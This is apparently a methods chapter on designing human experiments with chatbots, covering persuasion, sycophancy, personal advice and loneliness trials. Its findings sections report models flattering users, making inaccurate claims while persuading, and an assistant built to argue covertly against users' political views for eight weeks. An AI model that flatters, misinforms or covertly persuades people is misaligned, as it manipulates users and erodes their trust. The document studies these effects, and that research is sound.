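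Researchers also need to plan how a study ends, since some participants will have grown attached to the chatbot. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users protested, and the company soon restored it for paying customers. Researchers can announce the last day well ahead, let participants keep a copy of their conversations, and check on the participants a few weeks later. If an experiment asks people to stop using their chatbot, they should be free to return to it at any time, and researchers should not ask people who rely on it during crises to give it up.

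Many trials exclude anyone with recent suicidal thoughts or a serious mental illness. This protects those people during the trial, but the results cannot show that the chatbot is safe for them, and they will be able to use it once it is on sale. A team that excludes them should state this next to the main result. A separate study in a clinic, with fewer participants and daily contact with staff, is a safer way to find out how the chatbot affects these people.

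## Running short experiments on persuasion and advice

Once a team has a model, money and ethical approval, the quickest experiment it can run with people is a single online session. Participants answer some questions, talk to a chatbot for ten or twenty minutes, then answer the questions again. This is too short for the loneliness study, but it suits research on persuasion and advice because one conversation may be enough to change an opinion or a decision.

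### The procedure from recruitment to follow-up

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three persuasion experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, recruited through Prolific. Participants had to speak fluent English, pass a short writing test and agree to a consent form explaining that they might talk to an AI model. The writing test has to come before random assignment, because removing weak writers afterwards could leave the groups with different kinds of people.

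Each participant received one political issue at random, rated their agreement with three statements about it from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. This baseline measure makes an experiment much more precise, because most of the variation in people's final answers comes from opinions they already held. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, researchers who want an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point effect need about 1,090 people per group without a baseline. Adjusting for a baseline that has a correlation of 0.8 with the final answers cuts this to about 390. However, people who have just stated an opinion may want to appear consistent, or may guess what the study is about. Researchers can reduce both problems by mixing the key questions with others or asking them a few days earlier.

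The software then randomly assigned participants to a control group, a written message or a conversation. For each conversation, it also randomly chose the model, one of eight persuasion strategies and whether to give the model information about the participant. Because it made these choices separately, the researchers could estimate the effect of each feature without running a separate experiment for each one.

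Conversations lasted between two and ten turns. Participants could have stopped after two and still received their fee, but on average they continued for seven turns and nine minutes.

Researchers also need to check that the model behaved as they intended. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) used another model to count the suggestions in each conversation. The count confirmed that people in the advice groups received more advice than those in the control group. Without this check, a team that finds no effect can't tell whether advice is useless or the chatbot gave none.

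Participants in the persuasion experiments answered the same three questions again right after the conversation. Between 1.7% and 3.5% had dropped out since random assignment, with some signs that the rate differed between conditions. If the model had annoyed most of the people who left, the remaining participants would seem easier to persuade than the whole group. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis assuming that everyone who left had kept their original opinion, and their main results hardly changed.

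The session ended with a debriefing, in which researchers explained what the study was for. Debriefing is especially important after persuasion experiments because models sometimes make false claims to support their arguments. Participants who learn only that the model was trying to persuade them may still believe those claims, so a careful team would also correct the most harmful ones.

Hause Lin and colleagues, whose election experiments appeared in Nature in 2025, chose at random which side the chatbot took so that the study would not shift opinions overall, according to *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026). Unlike the team behind the Reddit experiment, they also told participants that they were talking to an AI.

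A follow-up shows whether the effect lasts. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from their first experiment again after a month, and Luettgau and colleagues contacted those in their advice trial again after two to three weeks. About 95% of the participants in the advice trial returned, at similar rates in every group. If far fewer had returned, the researchers could not have told whether an effect had faded or the people it affected had dropped out.

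### What the control group does

In the third experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation with GPT-4.5 moved opinions by 10.5 points more than no persuasive conversation, but by only 3.6 points more than a 200-word message from the same model. The first figure is more useful for judging how much a chatbot could change people's views, while a campaign that already sends out leaflets and is considering a chatbot would learn more from the second.

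Even the comparison with a written message does not isolate the effect of conversation, because the conversations left room for many more arguments. They lasted nine minutes on average, while people can read 200 words in about a minute. A longer text with the same facts would be a fairer comparison. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their own experiments were larger, and a small study can easily miss a difference of 3 or 4 points.

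The control group can also talk to a model about something else, so that both groups spend similar time typing and have the same novel experience. Luettgau and colleagues chose hobbies and interests as the control topic. Their trial can therefore test whether discussing a personal problem with a chatbot helps people more than casual chat does, but testing whether casual chat itself helps would require a third group with no conversation.

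Comparing AI with human persuaders can show whether it adds anything to what people could already do. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared chatbots arguing about immigration with a video of a human advocate and an unrelated video. The human video lasted 30 to 60 seconds and could not respond to the viewer, so any advantage the chatbots had might come from the format.

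The comparison is fairer when people and models write to participants in the same way. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary Prolific workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI was more persuasive than the experts. This result may not hold for doorstep conversations, because typed conversation suits a model that can produce a paragraph of facts in seconds. It applies most directly to campaigns that already text voters.

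### Which features made models more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues. Their main measure was the difference in final opinion, on a 0 to 100 scale, between people who talked to a persuasive model and the control group. The average conversation moved people by about 9 points. The table shows how much each feature added to this effect.

| Feature | Comparison | Added effect (points) |
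|---|---|---|
| Size | Ten times more computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Imitation | Training small and large open models on successful conversations, compared with no such training | 0.26 (could be chance) |
| Choosing replies, open models | Sending the reply that a second model predicts will persuade most, compared with an ordinary reply | 2.32 |
| Choosing replies, commercial models | The same comparison | 0.63 |
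| Instructions | Telling the model to use facts and evidence, compared with "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 |
| Personal information | Giving the model details about the participant, compared with giving it none | 0.43 |

Using personal information to tailor arguments made little difference, as in the Reddit experiment, although many people fear that AI will persuade voters this way. Developers' ordinary training choices mattered more. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, a larger gain than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. OpenAI has not published how the training of the two versions differed, so the researchers can't identify the cause.

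Choosing each reply from at least 12 candidates raised the persuasive effect of the small Llama 3.1 8B model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. A group with modest resources could use this method on a model it runs itself, without the safeguards of a commercial service.

The strategies that produced more checkable claims also persuaded people more. When instructed to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, but only 62% were accurate. Under other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. Across all the experiments, 81% of claims were accurate. The researchers checked the claims using a model with web search, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

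The researchers also looked for the combinations of features that worked best. The most persuasive conversations moved opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. In these conversations, 29.7% of the claims were inaccurate.

Inventing convincing facts might make models more persuasive, or models might make false claims only because they run out of true ones when they have to produce so many. To test this, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it did not become more persuasive. This is some evidence that the inaccuracy is a by-product, though the instruction changed accuracy so little that the test could have missed an effect. Believing a false claim is a harm in itself, even if a true one would have been just as persuasive.

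Among people who had talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the immediate change in opinion remained after a month, so a shift of 10 points would shrink to about 4.

### Conversations about real candidates

Opinions about a presidential candidate may be harder to change than opinions about a policy that people have barely considered. Lin and colleagues tested this before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, two months before the 2024 election, 2,306 participants rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump on a scale from 0 to 100 and exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported one of the candidates. The chatbot was instructed to be respectful, use facts and adapt its arguments to the participant's political preferences, according to Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025).

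When the conversation focused on policy, the chatbot for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. The chatbot for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Waldron reports that the 3.9-point shift was roughly four times that of traditional advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. The largest shift came in a test with about 500 people on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs.

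The effects may have been smallest in the American election because most voters already had firm views of both candidates. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that people who knew less about politics were the easiest to persuade, which fits this explanation. But the experiments differed in country, date and participants, so they don't isolate the cause of the smaller effects.

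About a third of the effect remained after a month. Facts again seemed to account for much of the persuasion, since chatbots that were not allowed to use them persuaded people far less. Most of the claims were accurate, but in all three countries the chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that supported left-leaning ones. Politically balanced groups of ordinary people confirmed this pattern, so it probably does not come from a bias in the model that checked the facts.

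In these studies, the same average shift in points can change very different numbers of votes. If everyone's rating of a candidate rises from 20 to 30 out of 100, no votes change, but if everyone's rating rises from 45 to 55, they may all change sides. Researchers can report the share of people who cross the midpoint as well as the average shift. They can also measure actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) recorded whether participants signed real petitions, and found that conversations with AI increased signing too.

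### Flattering answers and willingness to apologise

In the persuasion experiments, the researchers told the model what to argue for, but a chatbot can also influence people by agreeing with them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with or flatter users too much. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's members had judged all these posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models approved of the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases.

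Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested how such approval affects people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with an approving or disapproving model for eight turns. The approving model endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

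The table shows how much higher or lower people scored on seven-point scales when the reply approved.

| Measure | First imagined experiment (804 people) | Second imagined experiment (801 people) | Real conflicts (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
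| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People who read or heard approval were less willing to apologise or change their behaviour, yet they trusted the adviser more. Satisfaction ratings would therefore be higher for the model that left people less willing to make amends. In an exploratory analysis of participants' letters to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

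The second experiment also varied whether the reply was attributed to a person or an AI. Participants trusted the same text more when they thought a person had written it, but approval changed their judgement by about as much in both cases. Labelling advice as AI-generated is therefore unlikely to protect people from flattery.

These experiments lack a neutral control group. When the researchers tried neutral replies, readers often took them as approval. The differences in the table could therefore come from approval making people more stubborn, disapproval making them humbler, or both. A group that thought about the conflict without any advice would help separate these possibilities. The experiments do show how much people's views of their conflicts would change if a developer replaced approving answers with disapproving ones.

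The effects were smaller for real conflicts, perhaps because people knew the whole story and had already made up their minds. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in the preprint that they asked for ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes, so that participants could change their views without much distress. Nobody had judged who was at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. A model that always disapproves could push people to make peace with someone who mistreats them. The experiment measured what people intended to do, not whether they apologised.

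### Personal advice and what people did with it

Luettgau and colleagues did ask people what they had done. They recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in the United Kingdom, who each chose to answer questions about their health, career or relationships. Most then discussed that topic with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, while the control group talked about hobbies or interests. The researchers randomly assigned the people receiving advice to eight groups, which differed in whether GPT-4o had extra safety instructions, whether it gave specific steps or general suggestions, and whether it knew personal details about the participant.

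Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of people in the advice groups reported that they had followed the chatbot's advice. So did 59.5% of the control group, who had received suggestions about hobbies. The difference of 16 percentage points is more informative than the 75.6% figure, but it compares two kinds of advice, and taking up a new walking route is easier to report as a success than changing jobs. Some people would have done what the chatbot suggested anyway, and their number cannot be estimated from either group.

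Personal details raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%. People did not follow advice less often when the stakes were higher, based on a model's ratings of how consequential, reversible and time-consuming the advice was. Even among people with the most severe problems, 62% reported following the advice. The comparisons by stakes and severity are weaker evidence than the randomised comparison, because people brought their own problems and shaped the advice they received.

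Almost all the advice in this trial was safe. The researchers had trained a small model to spot harmful replies and replace them before participants saw them. After reviewing the replies this filter caught, they judged that 0.09% of all messages were potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 participants would have received at least one. The trial therefore shows how people respond to a chatbot with more protection than the ordinary product had.

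The advice did not make people feel better than talking about hobbies did. The researchers combined several questionnaires on mood, anxiety, depression and satisfaction into one well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, the advice groups scored 0.09 lower than the control group, relative to their starting scores. At the follow-up they scored 0.02 lower, with a 95% interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. Such scores usually have a standard deviation near 1, so the trial probably rules out even a small lasting advantage of one advice session over a conversation about hobbies.

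People who followed the advice reported better well-being than those who ignored it, but the control group showed the same pattern. The difference therefore does not show that the advice works, although a developer could quote it as evidence. People who are ready to make changes may both follow advice and feel better, or some participants may give positive answers to every question.

The control group also guards against overestimating harm. In each condition, around 6% to 8% of participants showed new or clearly worse symptoms of anxiety or depression at the follow-up. The rates were similar whether people had discussed their problems or their hobbies, so the chatbot's advice probably did not cause the symptoms. However, the study tested only one conversation with members of the general public, so it does not rule out a small risk to people in crisis.

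### Whether paid participants behave like voters and users

The obvious objection to all these experiments is that the researchers paid people to have the conversation. A voter can ignore a campaign's chatbot, close the window or change the subject. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that participants in the election experiments knew the chatbot would try to persuade them. Outside a study, people would also hear from the other side. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves call people's willingness to hold long political discussions a critical bottleneck.

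One reply is that participants kept talking well after they had earned their fee. That shows some interest in the conversation, but only among people who had already agreed to take part. Another is that short experiments might underestimate the danger. A participant spends nine minutes with an unfamiliar chatbot, whereas a familiar assistant could slip arguments into conversations for months.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether an AI assistant could covertly change its users' political views. They built an assistant with web search, voice and a phone app, powered by DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group used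 a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It could do so at most once per conversation, and only when a topic such as jobs or taxes made the argument relevant. The other two groups used the normal assistant.

In the final survey, one of these two groups had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income, much like those in the short experiments, while everyone else talked about autumn. This let the researchers compare the two kinds of persuasion in the same population.

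| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 SD | 0.31 to 0.41 SD |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The open conversation was about ten times as effective. This answers part of the objection, because people who had used an assistant for three months were still easy to persuade when it openly tried. The hidden version failed mainly because it rarely mentioned basic income and said little about it when it did. The subject came up in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in that group never saw a mention. In conversations that did mention it, the relevant sentences came to a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

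Rarity does not explain the whole difference. Velez and colleagues estimated that the hidden arguments moved the people who received them by 0.068 SD, still far below 0.36 SD. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings received more than twice as many arguments as people whose conversations offered few, but they did not change their minds more.

The timing of the measurements somewhat exaggerates the contrast, because the researchers measured opinions minutes after the open conversation but often weeks after a hidden argument. If the open conversation's effect faded as fast as the one Hackenburg and colleagues measured, about 0.14 SD would remain after a month, still twice the estimated effect on people who received the hidden arguments. Velez and colleagues cancelled a follow-up survey planned for four weeks later because the first effect was so small, and therefore did not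 measure how long either effect lasted.

People in the hidden-persuasion group were also slightly more likely to find the assistant biased and slightly less willing to keep using it, which would be a drawback for a company that attempted this. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that people are harder to persuade when they think a model is politically biased, so a company that argued more forcefully might lose some of the extra effect.

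The field experiment was not entirely natural either. Participants received $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, and knew they might see persuasive material. Only 4,423 people enrolled from 4.97 million invitations. Halfway through, the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to every group's assistant because too few people were seeing the arguments. These features probably made hidden persuasion easier than it would be in ordinary use. On the other hand, the experiment did not test what a company could do by training a model to persuade, instructing it to be less restrained or having it favour biased sources.

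To estimate an effect on a whole population, researchers need to know how many people have a persuasive conversation and how far it moves them. If a conversation moves people by 4 points and 2% of voters have one, average opinion among all voters moves by 0.08 points. Velez and colleagues quote figures from Anthropic that suggest political conversations are uncommon. In the last week of September 2026, about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. The share of people who ever ask will be higher, because one person may have hundreds of conversations before an election.

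A short experiment can partly measure how persuasion depends on who chooses to discuss a topic. Researchers could offer participants a choice of topics, pay them the same whatever they choose, and record how many pick politics. They could then compare the effect on people who would have chosen politics anyway with the effect on people who had to discuss it.

The objection is weaker against the studies of flattery and personal advice, because users start these conversations themselves. Luettgau and colleagues cite surveys and usage data suggesting that up to 20% of users regularly ask chatbots for personal advice. Even so, someone who opens a chatbot straight after a quarrel may be angrier than a participant who recalls an old one for a study, and may describe it less fairly. In the medical advice trial, even people with invented symptoms left out important details. Researchers could recruit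 people in the middle of a conflict, randomly assign the style of advice and ask both sides two weeks later whether anyone apologised. They would also need the other person's consent and should exclude conflicts involving violence or abuse.

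## Running experiments over weeks of daily use

Friendships and loneliness take weeks to change, so researchers who study them ask people to talk to a chatbot every day, or pay regular users to stop, and send them questionnaires during the study. Some participants forget, cheat or lose interest, which can distort the results even when researchers assign people to groups at random.

### Compliance and attrition

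Trials of daily use tend to require little of participants. In the joint trial by MIT and OpenAI, participants had to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. That is easy to fit into ordinary life, but it reveals little about people who talk to a chatbot all evening. In other trials, participants told to abstain can easily break the rule, since most carry an assistant on their phone. In both kinds of trial, researchers should check compliance against records of use, because people remember their own use poorly and may not want to admit to breaking the rules.

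Researchers need to measure use in the control group as well. Suppose 90% of the students who receive a university chatbot use it, but 40% of the other students start using a similar app on their own. The trial then compares groups whose use differs by only 50 percentage points, so it will underestimate the chatbot's effect on the people who use it.

An intention-to-treat analysis compares everyone in the groups to which they were randomly assigned, whether or not they complied. It measures the effect of offering the chatbot, and researchers can report a separate estimate for people who complied. Removing non-compliers from the chatbot group alone would bring back the selection effect that randomisation had dealt with. Students who keep up daily chats for twelve weeks may have fewer friends than those who stop after three days, and nobody can tell which members of the control group would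 have kept going.

Attrition, the loss of participants before a study ends, can hide serious harm. Suppose a chatbot raises the loneliness scores of 20 out of 200 students by 20 points and leaves the other 180 unchanged. The average rises by 2 points, enough for the university to withdraw the chatbot. But if those 20 students stop answering questionnaires, the remaining students show no change.

Researchers can limit dropout by paying people for each questionnaire even after they stop using the chatbot, since they may still be willing to stay in the study. They can also let everyone try the routine before randomising, as Velez and colleagues did in their eight-week persuasion experiment. Many of the people who would quit early then do so before they are assigned to groups, but the result applies only to people who are willing to persist.

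Longer studies tend to lose more participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, for about a year. Of the 1,182 people who answered the first survey, 439 (37.1%) answered the second. The researchers sensibly kept the 108 returning participants who no longer used chatbots and counted their use as zero. They adjusted the results for the missing people with a Heckman correction, which models who returns. Such corrections depend on assumptions about why people left, and the researchers could not check those assumptions by asking the 743 who did not come back.

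A long experiment needs at least one survey before it starts and one at the end. Surveys in between show whether an effect is growing or fading, and provide some data on people who drop out later. Asking participants each day how many people they met is likely to give more accurate answers than asking them to guess for the past fortnight, but the daily question may prompt them to ring a friend. Both groups should therefore answer the same questions on the same days.

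### Giving students a chatbot or a stranger to text

A trial at the University of British Columbia (UBC) comes close to the loneliness study that the university in the earlier example wants to run. *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. All three took place on Discord, a free messaging app.

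One group of students talked to Sam, a chatbot the researchers had instructed to listen, accept the student's feelings and check in like a caring friend. Another group texted a first-year student they did not know and were told to send at least one meaningful message a day. The control group wrote one sentence a day about their lives. The students filled in the UCLA Loneliness Scale before the study and on day 15, and answered a short survey every day.

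The diary also gave the control group a daily routine, but it took less time than the conversations. Petrova (2026) reports in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that both texting groups exchanged an average of eight to ten messages a day.

The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted another student. It fell by about 2% among those who texted Sam, and by about the same amount among those who wrote a sentence a day in a diary. For a student who starts at 40 on the scale from 20 to 80, these reductions come to 3.6 points and 0.8 points. Without the diary group, the smaller reduction might have looked like an effect of texting Sam.

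According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, students reported less negative mood after talking to Sam than the diary group did, but these brief improvements did not reduce their loneliness over the two weeks.

Sam's messages expressed more empathy than the human partners' did, so a lack of empathy in the messages cannot explain the result. The students expressed far less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suggests that people also need to care for someone else, and that with a chatbot "you never have the chance to give something back". This is plausible, but the researchers did not randomly vary how much support students could give.

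Other differences between the groups could also explain the result. The student pairs met briefly in the laboratory before they started texting, and a third of the participants in that group exchanged contact details at the end. A fellow student can also invite someone to a party or a study group. The trial therefore shows that a university could do more good by pairing up its students than by giving them this chatbot, but it doesn't show which part of the pairing helped. Pairing students with people in another city, without an in-person introduction, would better isolate the effect of texting a person.

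The UBC researchers caution that their study does not show that chatbots are harmful. They add that students have many chances to meet people, so a chatbot might be more useful to someone isolated, such as an elderly person living alone. Most of the students were not very lonely at the start. This limits how far the result applies, but it does not explain why fellow students helped and Sam did not, because random assignment made the two groups similar.

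### Other trials that gave people a chatbot

A much larger French trial did find harm. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked one group of adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. They had set out this comparison beforehand in their plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026). The AI group became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed in mood than the control group.

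*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes an experiment with 12,365 participants. Those assigned to talk to AI ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family in person, yet they rated their conversations enjoyable.

Louis Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that talking to AI may reinforce grievances or prolong rumination. The instructions might have contributed to this, because people in the treatment group had to find something personal to discuss every day and the control group had no such task. Thinking about their problems daily could have made people feel worse even without a chatbot. A diary group like UBC's would have tested this. The size of the effects is also important, because a trial with this many people can detect differences of about 0.05 SD, which may be too small to matter to most individuals.

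*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) found that AI companions relieved loneliness about as well as interacting with another person. This need not contradict the UBC trial. Students in that trial had the same partner for two weeks and could meet that person on campus, so they stood to gain more than people do from talking in an experiment to someone they will never see again.

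Chatbots may also do more for people who are very lonely. *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2025) describes a study of severely lonely students in China. Loneliness fell more among students who talked to Replika, a companion app, than among those who relied on standard psychological support, with improvements after one, three and five months. People recruited because of extreme scores tend to score closer to average later, whatever they do, but this should have affected both groups if they were equally lonely at the start.

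The evidence is limited for elderly people, whom the UBC researchers thought might benefit. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness, but this is hard to interpret without a similar group who did not use it. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* combined three randomised trials, some of which may have used robots, with 190 participants in total. It estimated a reduction of 0.67 SD, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a reduction of 2.57 SD to an increase of 1.23 SD, so the trials are compatible with either a very large benefit or serious harm.

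Results also depend on the chatbot's purpose and what it is compared with. *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (Psychiatric News, 2025) reports that a chatbot designed for therapy reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and disordered eating more than being on a waiting list did. This supports offering the chatbot to patients who would otherwise wait for treatment, but not using an ordinary companion app to make friends. People on a waiting list may also put off looking for other help, which can make the treatment look more effective.

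*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to chat with a companion chatbot or play word games daily for 21 days. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, according to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). Four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot, which is a reason for caution when a company or critic cites frequent use as proof of addiction.

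### Altering the voice and the topic

The trial by MIT and OpenAI gave everyone a chatbot and varied what it was like. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., version of March 2025) describes how 981 American adults used ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, combining three ways of communicating with three kinds of topic.

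Some participants typed, some spoke to a voice with a neutral, professional manner, and others spoke to a more expressive voice. Within each group, a third discussed whatever they liked, a third received a daily personal topic, such as what they were grateful for, and a third received a daily impersonal topic, such as how historical events shaped technology. The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that harms the rest of a person's life.

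The March 2025 version reported several differences between conditions. For example, among people who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, those who used either voice were slightly less lonely at the end than those who typed. The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), instead reports no significant effect of the assigned conditions on any of the four outcomes.

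Comparing people who used the chatbot for "the same amount of time" is a weakness in the earlier analysis. Participants with the expressive voice used the chatbot for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 minutes for those who typed. If the voice encouraged some lonely people to talk for longer, people who talked to it for six minutes and people who typed for six minutes may have differed from the start. Adjusting for something the assigned condition changed can create differences between groups that randomisation had made alike. Researchers should compare the whole groups first and treat any such adjustment as exploratory.

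The absence of a significant effect is fairly informative. About 327 people used each form of the chatbot, and their starting loneliness closely predicted their final loneliness, so the trial could probably have detected a difference of about 0.1 SD between two of the forms. In the conversation records, both the people and the chatbot behaved differently across conditions, which suggests that the conditions did create different experiences. But participants averaged only 5.32 minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about how a seductive voice affects someone who listens to it for two hours.

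Participants' use of the chatbot ranged from about 1 minute to nearly 28 minutes a day. Those who used it more were lonelier at the end of the study, spent less time with other people, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. This pattern appeared with every voice and topic, and it seems to confirm people's fears about chatbots.

The researchers did not randomly assign how much participants used ChatGPT, however. A participant whose closest friend moves away in the second week may become lonelier and then talk to ChatGPT more. Someone who loses a job may have more free time and less company. Heavy use and loneliness would then rise together even if the chatbot had no effect. The analysis adjusted for loneliness at the start, but not for what happened afterwards, and one questionnaire measures initial loneliness imperfectly. To find out whether heavy use causes loneliness, researchers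 would have to ask a randomly chosen half of the participants to talk for, say, thirty minutes a day and the other half for five.

The trial also had no group without a chatbot. After four weeks, participants were on average slightly less lonely and spent slightly less time with other people. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could have caused both changes. The trial therefore cannot show whether using ChatGPT for a month is better or worse than not using it, and the similar results across conditions do not show that it is harmless.

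In *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), researchers from OpenAI and MIT present the trial alongside an analysis of ChatGPT conversations. They advise against generalising the results. They describe the links between heavy use and worse outcomes as correlations, and add that changes in well-being may take longer than a month to appear. They also note that all the participants were in the United States and spoke English with the chatbot, and that their answers may not reflect how they felt.

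### How friendly a chatbot should be

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a British trial that used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal calculations to change its behaviour. The researchers added different amounts of it to Llama 3.1 70B to make five versions, whose manner ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. Unlike a written instruction, this setting is hard for users to override by asking the model to behave differently.

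The researchers randomly assigned 2,026 adults to one of these versions. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, either about personal matters or about British politics, and 89% completed the study. On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones after the first conversation, but 4 points more engaging after the twentieth. Developers who choose a chatbot's personality from ratings of first conversations would therefore overestimate how much people will like it later.

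Attachment did not fade in the same way. The warmer versions raised people's sadness about ending their conversations by about 6 points on average, and this sadness grew over the month. It rose most in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so a study that stopped after three weeks would have missed much of the increase. Participants became most attached to moderately warm versions, and the warmest put some people off.

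A month of conversations brought no discernible benefit to participants' psychological and social health. To study the effect of repeated use, Kirk and colleagues also recruited 1,506 people who talked to the model only once and answered questions a month later. But people were not randomly assigned to the daily or one-off study, so comparisons between the two are weaker than comparisons between warm and cold versions of the model within each study.

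### Taking assistants away for two weeks

Trials that give people chatbots can't easily show the effects of years of past use. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, therefore ran a deactivation experiment with daily ChatGPT users, using a method from earlier studies that paid people to leave Facebook. The Stanford-led team randomly assigned 306 people to give up AI assistants for fourteen days and 319 to give them up for one day.

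The participants mainly browsed the web with Chrome, had used ChatGPT for at least a month and spent at least 15 minutes a day on it. They also had to be willing to stop for $40 a week, and 2,895 of the 7,900 people the researchers screened were. People who could not do their jobs without AI presumably refused, so the experiment cannot show how stopping would affect them. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of participants, and only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection, so this was not a study of people with AI companions.

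The one-day break for the control group was meant to solve two problems. If the control group had nothing to give up, only the treatment group might guess that the researchers were looking for benefits of abstaining, and answer accordingly. People in the treatment group might also drop out more often, because their task was harder. Asking everyone to abstain for some time makes the groups' experiences more alike, although people in the treatment group still know they have gone two weeks without ChatGPT.

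A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses belonging to AI assistants. It also checked each participant's list of recent ChatGPT conversations, which included those on other devices, so it would detect ChatGPT use on a phone. Researchers would learn that a participant had used a different assistant on a phone only if the participant admitted it in a survey.

| | Two weeks without AI | One day without AI |
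|---|---|---|
| Assigned by chance | 306 | 319 |
| Completed the final survey of the two weeks | 263 (85.9%) | 237 (74.3%) |
| Fully complied, among those who completed it | 214 (81.4%) | 217 (91.6%) |

The extension and the payments worked fairly well, but the headline compliance rates exclude everyone who dropped out. Of the 306 people assigned to go two weeks without AI, 214 (70%) are known to have done so.

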